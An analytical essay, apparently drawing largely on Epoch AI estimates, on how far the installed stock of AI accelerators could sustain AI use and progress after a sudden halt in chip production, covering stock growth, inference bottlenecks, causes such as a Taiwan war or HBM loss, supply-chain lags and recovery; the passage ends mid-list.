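# AI progress after a sudden halt in chip production: what the accelerators already installed can and cannot sustain

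## The question and the terms it needs

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the huge number of parallel multiplications and additions that large AI models require. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan.

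A war, a natural disaster or a deliberate ban could stop this output abruptly. The accelerators already in data centres would keep running, but it is much harder to say whether AI would keep improving, and for how long. Few people have tried to work it out. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post on the subject, says that a conflict over Taiwan would almost certainly slow AI progress. It suggests that the larger existing American stock of chips might be an advantage, and asks for someone better informed to model the question.

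### What accelerators do, and why developers keep buying them

People in the AI industry call computing power "compute". Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) uses the word broadly to cover processing hardware, networking and storage. Accelerators are the main part of compute and the scarce one. AI developers use them for training, inference and experiments.

Training is the process that produces a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone asks a question and accelerators compute the reply. Each answer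 now takes more computation because newer "reasoning" systems work through a long chain of intermediate steps before replying.

Experiments also take a great deal of the hardware, though they get less attention. Before a developer commits to a big training run, its researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs that produce released models took about 10% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

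R&D compute is the compute used for experiments and training, as opposed to inference compute, which serves users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its fleet about evenly between the two in 2025. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference that year, a larger share for R&D than OpenAI's.

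Developers buy more accelerators largely because more computation has reliably produced better models. Under this pattern, which researchers call "scaling laws", multiplying training compute by ten improves performance by a roughly predictable amount. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warn that it is an observed regularity and is not guaranteed to hold. Relying on it, developers have increased the computation in the largest training runs about fivefold a year. They also need accelerators to serve users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

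### Stock, flow and the H100-equivalent

The *installed stock* is all the accelerators working in data centres at a given moment. The *flow* is the computing power of the new accelerators that arrive in a period, such as a quarter or a year. *Attrition* is the share of the stock that fails or goes into retirement each year. One line of arithmetic connects them:

stock next year = stock this year × (1 − attrition) + flow

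A *production halt* is an abrupt stop, complete or nearly so, in the output of new accelerators. The flow of new chips into use falls to zero only after a delay, because chips already in the *pipeline* (begun, finished, sold or delivered, but not yet running) continue to arrive for a while. After that, the stock of installed chips can only shrink. A shock that only makes chips or electricity more expensive does not count. When the 2026 war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, Epoch AI did not expect even a prolonged conflict to greatly affect the buildout of AI computing unless it escalated dramatically.

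Policy proposals already use the distinction between stock and flow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats chip sales as a relatively short-term matter, because a chip's life cycle is typically only a few years, and manufacturing capacity as a lasting one, because a factory can add to the stock for many years. It mentions a ban on all new AI chips, which would be a deliberate production halt, as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

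AI chips are usually counted in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit figure instead.

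The unit is based on rated specifications, which can differ from real performance. It counts peak operations and leaves out memory and the links between chips, on which inference particularly depends. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Sales figures also overstate how much hardware is in operation. Developers and cloud companies had bought roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only about 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes.

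### Two kinds of buffer

An accelerator that answers a million questions today can answer a million more tomorrow, so the installed stock would not be used up the way an oil reserve is. Accelerators do eventually break down, but their owners have mostly replaced them because better ones became available. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes how each new generation offers more computation per dollar and per watt, which lowers the price of the old one. A production halt would remove that pressure because no new generation would arrive.

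Computing time cannot be saved for later the way oil can, so any hour an accelerator sits idle is lost.

An airline after the closure of every aircraft factory is a better comparison. It can fly its present timetable for years. If it wants to open new routes, it has to take aircraft off old ones. So "buffer" can mean two different things:

- A *usage buffer* keeps today's level of AI use going. It lasts until attrition has shrunk the stock below what that level of use requires.
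- A *growth buffer* keeps capabilities improving at something like the earlier pace. It lasts for as long as developers can find gains that do not need a larger stock.

An invented developer shows how far apart these are. Suppose it has 1 million H100e, a little less than Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Half the fleet serves users and half does R&D. Once a year the developer takes 300,000 H100e out of the R&D half for ninety days and trains its new flagship model. (That comes to about 15% of its R&D compute for the year, within the range that Denain and Wu found.) The computation in the run is the product of four quantities:

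operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the run achieves 30% of that peak, it performs about 7 × 10^26 operations in all.

If the fleet quadruples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025, the next flagship model can train on 1.2 million H100e for the same ninety days. That provides four times as much training computation without reducing the computing available to users or researchers.

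If the fleet stays at 1 million H100e, the developer can serve its users as before and train another model with 7 × 10^26 operations each year, using whatever better methods its researchers have found in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a fleet of that size could run dozens of trainings on the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at once. But a model that takes four times as many operations needs 1.2 million H100e for 90 days, which is more than the developer has even with every product switched off. It could train that model on the original 300,000 H100e in 360 days, or stop all experiments and use the entire R&D half of the fleet for 216 days. The next step, to sixteen times the original operations, would occupy the whole fleet for 432 days.

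So the frozen developer has a good usage buffer, and its growth buffer depends on what it is willing to give up and how clever its researchers are. Even the usage buffer might not be comfortable, because it preserves only the level of use on the day of the halt. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a GPU had already risen by about 30% in the first months of that year.

### The case for a strong buffer, and the case against

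The optimistic case (optimistic for anyone who wants AI progress to continue, that is) concerns the growth buffer. It runs as follows.

1. Installed accelerators keep working for years, and use does not consume them.
2. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use only part of the installed stock. They could obtain more chips without anyone making more.
3. Software improves without new chips, because better methods give the same capability for less computation.
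4. So capabilities could keep growing for years after a production halt.

For leading chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The think tank IFP also gives roughly four years. Both figures describe how long a design stayed competitive while better ones kept arriving, so they are weak evidence of when the hardware fails, and a chip with no successor could well stay in frontier use for longer. An analyst argues in *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) that chips no longer used for frontier training are put to other uses.

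The *headroom* in the stock is the part that the largest developers are not using. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had access to probably less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and much else, so a developer that wanted it would have to outbid or displace its current users.

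The claim about software concerns *algorithmic progress*. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that estimates the yearly improvement at between twofold and sixfold. Such gains also spread quickly. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* notes that cloud providers need months to buy and install a new generation of GPUs, while a developer can install a software update the day after someone invents it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogued past innovations and the hardware used to develop them, concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

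The opposing case accepts that the chips keep working. It denies that working chips are enough.

1. Capabilities have grown because developers put ever more computation into training and experiments.
2. They could do so because the stock grew, in both the number and the quality of its chips.
3. The software gains of the same years came out of experiments that ran on this growing stock.
4. So capabilities would grow more slowly once the stock stopped growing, even if no chip ever failed.

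*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites a breakdown in which about 40% of the growth in training compute came from more chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer training runs. A halt ends the supply of better chips at once. Developers can then get more chips for training only by taking them from other uses, which provides a one-time gain. Training runs can still get longer, but each extra month of training delays the model by a month.

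Buyers' behaviour is also evidence that having more compute helps. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* argues that if having less were an advantage, companies would be selling off their chips and algorithmic innovations would increasingly come from compute-poor universities, but the opposite is happening. It concedes that scarcity did push some Chinese companies to use their compute more efficiently. Epoch AI, whose figures support much of the optimistic case, calls the scaling of compute "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress", but says in the same passage that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount.

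Much of the disagreement is about whether software would keep improving at its old rate if the stock of accelerators used for experiments stopped growing. Either side can cite OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although its final training run probably used less computation. But over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

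## How large the installed stock is compared with a year of new chips

The halt hurt the hypothetical developer in the last section only because its fleet would otherwise have quadrupled. Worldwide, the damage also depends on how many chips a normal year would have added, relative to the number already installed. No chip company publishes a full count of the accelerators it sells. The most complete public figures are estimates that Epoch AI derives from company accounts, executives' remarks and industry analysts' reports.

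### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia matters most, because its chips provide over 60% of the total computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue from data-centre computing. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, based on what Nvidia's managers have told investors about the mix. It then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get a number of chips, and converts that number into H100e. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200 chips in the first quarter of 2025, at roughly $37,000 each, for a total of $19 billion. A B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so these chips add 1.3 million H100e to the total.

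Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can be used to check this result. He put sales outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips (mainly the B200 and B300). Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is a little high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, whose chips each count for more H100e. Huang's round numbers would make the combined total for the two generations about 8% higher than the model's, measured in H100e.

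The other designers disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's statements and divides them by a chip price estimated from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that two data-centre campuses serving Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Its guess that this was about half of all Trainium2s gave a total of 2.5 million. Epoch AI has since relied mainly on a figure that Amazon disclosed.

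Analysts disagree most about the output of the Chinese company Huawei. Estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). You and colleagues favored the higher figure, which converts to 530,000 H100e. That is about 4% of the world's sales that year, so even a large error would barely change the total.

Epoch AI considers most of its estimates for a given chip and quarter accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The totals include chips that are not yet running and chips that have since failed or been retired. They leave out chips from smaller designers and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the unsold inventory of Nvidia and others. But an error that inflates every year's count by the same proportion does not affect the growth rate, so the growth rate, which is used to calculate the effects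 of a halt, is more reliable than the totals.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Excluding cooling and other equipment, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI's later figure of 20 million by the end of 2025 is higher mainly because the January data were incomplete for the last quarter.

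Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales, measured in H100e, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales in each of the first three quarters of 2026 were 2.5 times those in the same quarter of 2025, the cumulative total reached roughly 44 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation, but Google's chips fit it well. Epoch AI puts TPU shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times the roughly 0.8 million its sales table gives for the same quarter of 2025.

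### Why the growth figures differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for similar-sounding quantities. It reports that computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the global stock tripled in 2025.

The 3.3 is higher than the 2.5 mostly because it covers a longer period. Epoch AI presents the 3.3 as growth in total available computing capacity, but it comes from a trend line fitted to quarterly sales, which the 2.5 also describes. The longer period includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Later growth was slower, so a line through the whole period is steeper than one that starts in 2024. The 3.3 also has a wide 90% confidence interval, from 2.7 to 4.1.

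A smaller problem with the longer series is that it covers only Nvidia and Google before 2024 and adds the other designers all at once in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the growth rate, because it estimates that the late entrants made up under 10% of production at that point. But in its table they account for about 25% of the H100e for that quarter. The table partly overstates their share, because it spreads Amazon's 2024 sales of Trainium2 evenly over the year, although the chip became available only towards the end. Even so, adding these designers all at once probably makes 3.3 somewhat too high.

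The installed stock tripled in 2025, but a stock can grow at a different rate from sales. If sales grow by the same factor every year, the stock eventually grows by that factor too. After a boom, though, the stock grows faster than sales for a while, because there are so few chips from before the boom compared with new ones. If the stock at the end of 2024 was one unit, buyers added two units in 2025. If sales then grow 2.5-fold in 2026, buyers add five units and the stock grows 2.7-fold, to eight units. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, buyers add 12.5 units and the stock grows 2.6-fold.

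In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple again that year, based on the big cloud companies' spending plans. Its October sales figure implies slightly less growth. It also sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not booked any sales of it by July.

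*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar pace for individual machines, with the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Its dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and the largest machines may not grow at the same rate as the whole stock. For a halt that began in late 2026, 2.5 is the most sensible annual growth factor to use, with 3 and 3.3 as higher cases.

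### What a missing year of chips amounts to

Suppose the stock multiplies by a factor g each year. A year ago it was 1/g of its present size, and everything else has arrived since:

share of the stock less than a year old = 1 − 1/g

At a growth factor of 2.5 this comes to 60%, and at 3.3 to 70%. Now suppose production stops and no chips fail. After T years the stock is the same size as before, while on the old trend it would have multiplied by g once for each year:

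frozen stock ÷ stock on the old trend = 1/g^T

| Growth without the halt | Share of stock under a year old at the halt | Frozen stock against trend after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 3-fold a year | 67% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 70% | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Sales stay flat at the last year's level, after 2.5-fold growth | 60% | 63% | 45% | 36% |

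Actual sales roughly match the formula's prediction. The quarterly entries in Epoch AI's table add up to about 16.5 million H100e sold between the start of 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 11.6 million, or 70%, were less than a year old, and 85% were less than eighteen months old.

That is a surprisingly young stock, and people have found such figures hard to believe. In a 2022 online discussion of Taiwan's chip industry, a commenter asked whether attacks on chip factories would matter much, given all the chips that already existed. The commenter reasoned that if computing power per chip doubled every eighteen months, eighteen months of production would match all the computing power the world already had, and dismissed that idea as too extreme.

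The comment was about computing power in general, and the pattern was already more extreme for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips had been growing 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling about every ten months. Sales in the eighteen months to September 2025 came to more than five times all earlier sales.

Stopping the factories would leave the world with far less computing power a year or two later than it would otherwise have had, but would change almost nothing by the next morning. If the figure is 40% after one year, the missing 60% is growth that companies had been counting on, not chips they would lose. The youth of the stock also helps with the usage buffer, because most of the chips would start the halt with nearly all of their working lives ahead of them.

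The first three rows of the table compare the frozen stock with a growth trend that might have ended anyway. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and warns that this spending may not keep growing rapidly after that year. If growth was about to slow, the loss from a halt would be smaller than those rows suggest. The last row gives a rough lower bound on the loss by assuming that, without a halt, the industry would have stopped growing and sold only as much computing power each year as it did in the year before the halt. Even then, two years without new chips would leave the world with less than half the stock it would otherwise have had. The loss would be much smaller only if sales had been about to collapse.

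A halt would also stop chips from getting better, and recent growth in computing power has come largely from better chips. Over the longer run, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth of leading machines equally to the number of chips and their quality, with a 1.6-fold increase a year from each. At Nvidia in 2025, nearly all the growth came from quality. According to Epoch AI's table, the company sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, but the combined computing power of the chips sold rose 2.9-fold because Blackwell had replaced Hopper. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon in one package, so the factories' output of silicon grew by more than the count of chips suggests. If production had stopped in the summer of 2026, the stock would have consisted mostly of Blackwell and its contemporaries, with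 hardly any Rubin chips.

### What peak speed leaves out

All these calculations count chips by peak operations per second. That is a reasonable measure for training, where chips process many examples in parallel and do a lot of arithmetic with each number they fetch from memory. It is less reliable for inference. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost and speed of generating text with separate limits for arithmetic, the rate at which chips read from memory, the capacity of the network between them, and communication delays. Any of the last three can slow a chip that has arithmetic capacity to spare.

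Chips that count equally in H100e can differ widely in memory capacity and bandwidth. Epoch AI groups Nvidia's H100 and H200 together, and each counts as one H100e. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, and the H200 with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes a second.

If a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up 70 gigabytes, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory to generate each token. This takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds, so no single conversation can run faster than about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. An H200 takes under 15 milliseconds and can reach about 69 tokens a second.

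The difference in memory size matters even more. A chip can serve many conversations at once because each reading of the weights serves all of them. But each conversation needs its own memory for a record of the text so far (the KV cache), which grows as the conversation gets longer. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for these records and the H200 has 71, so the H200 can hold about seven times as many conversations of the same length. Operators of large models spread the weights over several chips, which leaves more memory on each chip for these records but makes the links between the chips more important.

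AI agents make heavy demands on these things because an agent has to keep the whole history of a long task available. SemiAnalysis describes how these long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move parts of them to slower memory and from one chip to another.

H100e is still useful as a measure for inference. On one test with MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 models, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Chip comparison* measured AMD's MI355X chip producing 2.3 to 2.4 times as many tokens as an H100, depending on how fast each user's text had to appear. Epoch AI's table counts the same chip as 2.5 H100e, which is close. The B200 also has about 2.4 times the memory speed of an H100 and 2.25 times the memory, so its advantage in memory is similar to its advantage in peak arithmetic.

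Across the whole range of hardware, however, agentic inference capacity has grown 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for raw computing. The first figure comes from the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 and which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Since the B200's gain over the H100 is no larger in memory than in operations per second, better links between chips probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI reports that customers mostly buy Blackwell chips in racks of 72. The B300 may also have contributed, since it has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200 but the same H100e value.

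With 4.6-fold annual growth, the same formulas give a much worse result for inference. About 78% of the capacity for running agents would be less than a year old when production stopped. The frozen capacity would be 22% of what the trend would have supplied after one year, and about 5% after two. For 8-bit computing, which grows 2.6-fold a year, the figures are 38% and 15%.

The two-year figure is not very reliable because it extends a single year's growth, and that year included a change of chip generation that the industry might not have repeated so soon. The one-year figure is more plausible, but it also assumes that Rubin or something like it would have brought another jump of the same size. Still, a count in H100e probably understates how much a halt would hold back the spread of AI agents, perhaps by a wide margin.

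Inference capacity was getting scarce even with chip factories running. In mid-2026, Epoch AI judged that a compute crunch was probably near, especially for the long conversations that agents depend on. It expected the most capable models to become more expensive, everyday users to move to smaller and cheaper ones, and AI companies to put more work into serving models efficiently. A halt would push developers and users toward the same changes, and no new chips would arrive to ease the shortage. Epoch AI did not expect the crunch to leave ordinary users worse off than before, because it thought small models would soon match the best models then available. A company that had planned to run many more agents would have a harder time.

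## What could stop production, and how soon and how long it would be felt

If every factory shut on the same day, no half-made chip were finished, and production never restarted, the stock of accelerators would fall to 40% of its trend within a year. In a real halt, some factories might survive, chips already on their way would keep arriving for months, and companies would start rebuilding at once. How much this would reduce the shortfall depends mostly on what caused the halt.

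### What an AI chip needs

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers three scarce ingredients of an accelerator:

- *Logic wafers* are the discs of silicon that carry the processors.
- *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data.
- *Advanced packaging* joins the processor and the memory on one base. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version, CoWoS.

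Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips. Two of the three main makers of memory chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, have their factories in South Korea.

AI companies use a much larger share of some of these ingredients than of others. In 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic wafers, but 87% of its CoWoS capacity and 90% of the world's HBM. If half of the advanced wafers were lost, AI companies could in principle still get all they needed by outbidding phone makers. If half of the HBM were lost, output of AI chips would fall by more than 40% even if their designers bought all that was left, because other buyers use so little of it.

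| Cause | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| War or blockade around Taiwan | Most leading-edge wafers and nearly all packaging of AI chips | HBM from South Korea; wafers from Arizona, Samsung and Intel; probably China's own factories |
| Earthquake near one group of factories | Up to about a third of TSMC's Taiwanese output | TSMC's other sites |
| Loss of HBM or of advanced packaging | Nearly all AI chips | Phone and computer processors that need neither |
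| Shortage of gas, electricity or helium | Less profitable factories first | AI chips, as long as suppliers can still deliver |

### War, blockade and earthquake

A war over Taiwan would come closest to halting production completely. SemiAnalysis reports that over 90% of TSMC's capacity is on the island, along with 87% of its more than 83,000 employees. The factories could stop even if they weren't bombed. In their study of a Chinese invasion for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason note that the lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them.

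They doubt that Taiwan would blow up its own factories, since this would cripple its economy and probably not deter China. They find sabotage more credible. An engineer can disable a factory without destroying the building by contaminating the optics of a lithography machine, and might do so regardless of what the government had decided.

A blockade could also stop production, though more slowly. Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), and the gas has to be shipped in as a liquid. Zuhair claims in *Middle East Conflict Could Trigger a 'Black Swan' For Chips* that the island's reserves last only a few days. A guest on ChinaTalk's 2022 podcast *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* also raised the possibility of cyberattacks on the power grid.

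The obvious survivor is TSMC's site in Arizona, where one chip factory, or fab, is working and three more are under construction, according to In Business Magazine's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. But finished wafers still need packaging and testing before they become accelerators. In 2026 TrendForce reported that many of the Arizona chips still have to go back to Asia for advanced packaging. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from the same year, says they go back to Taiwan for both packaging and testing.

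Packaging capacity in Arizona should grow, though not soon. TSMC has agreed to buy packaging services, which may include CoWoS, from the American company Amkor. Amkor expects to start production at its campus near Phoenix in early 2028, and TSMC plans to have its own first packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. If Taiwan were cut off before these plants were running, Arizona could still make silicon for AI chips, but there would be nowhere ready to package most of it.

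Damage to a single site would be far less serious, because TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stand in three main groups of similar size, in the north, centre and south of the island. Tom's Hardware reported an expert's warning that one well-placed missile could make it impossible to get a new iPhone for three years. That may be true of a product that relies on one factory. In an online discussion of earthquake risk, a commenter put the expected loss from a large earthquake at a third of capacity for up to 50 days, which is less than 5% of a year's output. An earthquake that ruined every wafer in progress at all three sites would delay output by about 100 days. The delay would run to years only if the earthquake wrecked the buildings.

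Losing HBM would stop AI chip production almost as thoroughly as losing Taiwan, and the shortage would arrive sooner. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. On Epoch AI's assumptions, about three-quarters of this belonged to Nvidia's GPU business and half of that was HBM, or roughly $1.4 billion. Nvidia used about $24 billion of HBM in 2025, so at that rate its reserve would have lasted about three weeks. The memory makers presumably hold some stock of their own, but TSMC would soon have processors it could not finish.

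### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The 2026 war in Iran was a real test of how supply shortages affect chipmakers. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. This held back liquefied natural gas and about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Natural gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

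Epoch AI argued in April that AI chip production would probably continue anyway, because chipmakers can afford to pay more than almost anyone else. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, this cost about $3 billion, under 3% of its revenue. If the price of power rose tenfold, the bill would reach roughly 30% of revenue, still below TSMC's operating margin of more than 50%.

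TSMC could also pass higher electricity costs on to its customers. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays its suppliers about $10,000, and the suppliers spend about half of that making the chip. These margins can absorb a very large rise in electricity prices.

The argument about helium is similar, but Epoch AI is less sure of it. The semiconductor industry uses 24% of the world's helium, according to one source. If chipmakers kept all of that during a one-third cut in supply, everyone else, including hospitals with MRI scanners, would have about 43% less. Experts who spoke to the *New York Times* thought chipmakers could outbid other users, though the logistics might be difficult. South Korea said its reserves would last through June, and its memory makers were looking for more helium in the United States.

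Zuhair's worry about reserves is the best objection to this argument. A high bid is useless if the gas tanks are empty, and governments may ration power instead of auctioning it. Epoch AI thinks Taiwan and South Korea would give fabs priority over other industrial users. Taiwan's government also said a "major" gas-producing country had promised to meet Taiwan's needs.

The evidence since then favours Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments were still on their previous growth trend in the third quarter of 2026, and many of those chips would have been in TSMC's fabs during the spring.

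It was a fairly mild test, though. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, although shipping had not meaningfully resumed by the next day. More importantly, gas from other countries could still reach Taiwan. Chipmakers' profits would be little help in a blockade of the island itself, because paying more for gas would not get tankers into port.

### From wafer to working chip

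How long new accelerators would keep entering service after a halt depends on how long each step takes. Production takes months, and putting a finished accelerator into service takes months more.

| Step | Usual time | Time until the chip is running, from the start of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Making the wafer | About 14 weeks | 37–50 weeks |
| Testing the wafer and cutting it up | About 2 weeks | 23–36 weeks |
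| Packaging with HBM, final assembly and testing | About 8 weeks | 21–34 weeks |
| Server assembly, delivery, installation and start-up | 13–26 weeks | 13–26 weeks |

TSMC does not disclose how long a wafer spends in the fab. The usual guess is about 100 days for an advanced process, based on one day per layer and about 100 layers. Epoch AI assumes that the wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale, though both times vary by several weeks. It allows one or two quarters in total for everything after the sale.

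The estimate of the hardware running at the end of 2025 is wide because it allows one to two quarters for installation. Of the 20 million H100e sold by then, 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. If sales had stopped on December 31, the computing power in use would still have grown by 25% to 67% over the following months as the remaining hardware was installed.

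The same reasoning works for other dates. If the total sold grows by a factor g each year, then:

share of sold chips that are running = 1/g^(lag in years)

At an annual growth factor of 2.5, this gives 80% of sold capacity already running if the lag is one quarter, and 63% if it is two. If cumulative sales had reached about 44 million H100e by the end of September 2026, then 9 to 16 million H100e were not yet running. The 16 million, which assumes the longer lag, is more than was running worldwide nine months earlier.

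Some chips wait longer because their owner has no electricity or building for them, but it is hard to tell how many. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in early 2026 that cloud companies had arranged their power years ahead and that chip supply was the bottleneck. He was repeating what customers had told him when they asked for more chips, so this evidence is not entirely neutral.

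Energy prices can also lengthen the wait. Epoch AI thinks an energy crunch could stop some planned data centres in Europe and Asia from being built, by raising their total costs by 10–20%. It expects existing ones to keep running, since an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000. After a production halt, any queue would eventually clear, because waiting chips could go into buildings intended for chips that never arrived.

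Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 also showed unsold inventory of $8.8 billion in unfinished products and $8.8 billion in finished ones, valued at what they cost to make. The finished goods included about 700,000 H200s, which Nvidia hoped to sell in China. Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of the inventory belongs to the GPU business. If a Blackwell chip costs Nvidia about $10,000, as in the example of the $40,000 GPU, the two categories held about 3.5 million H100e between them. This estimate is rough, and a lower cost per chip would raise it, but it is close to what the whole industry was selling in a quarter.

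How many of the chips already in the supply chain would reach customers depends on the cause of the halt. If governments banned new wafers but let companies finish the old ones, the last accelerators would come into use nine months to a year after the last wafer went into production. In a war, most of the unfinished chips would be stuck in Taiwan. Buyers could rely only on finished chips outside the island, and new capacity would run out within three to six months. Prices would rise much sooner, because buyers would know on the first day that production had stopped.

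### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of how long it would take to recover from the loss of TSMC range from 20 months to about 15 years. The range is wide partly because "recovery" can mean making some advanced chips again, matching TSMC's technology, or replacing everything it produced.

The shortest estimate appears in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which cites a report estimating that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The post does not explain the reasoning behind the number, which probably does not include the time needed to replace the lost factories. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build, and he expects TSMC's spending in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year, a little in 2027 and a significant amount only in 2028 and 2029. That is the schedule for a company with all its engineers and suppliers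 in place. Twenty months is more plausible as the time Samsung or Intel would need to match TSMC's technology in fabs they already own.

Matching the technology would not immediately produce Nvidia's chips, because a design made for TSMC's process will not run on anyone else's. In a 2023 online discussion, forecasters who were sceptical that transformative AI would arrive by 2043 estimated that losing TSMC would delay it by "a handful of years". They went through the work step by step:

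1. Nvidia bids for capacity at Samsung.
2. Samsung finds out which of its existing contracts it can escape.
3. Engineers at both companies adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process.
4. Samsung makes new photomasks (the stencils for the circuits) and starts production.
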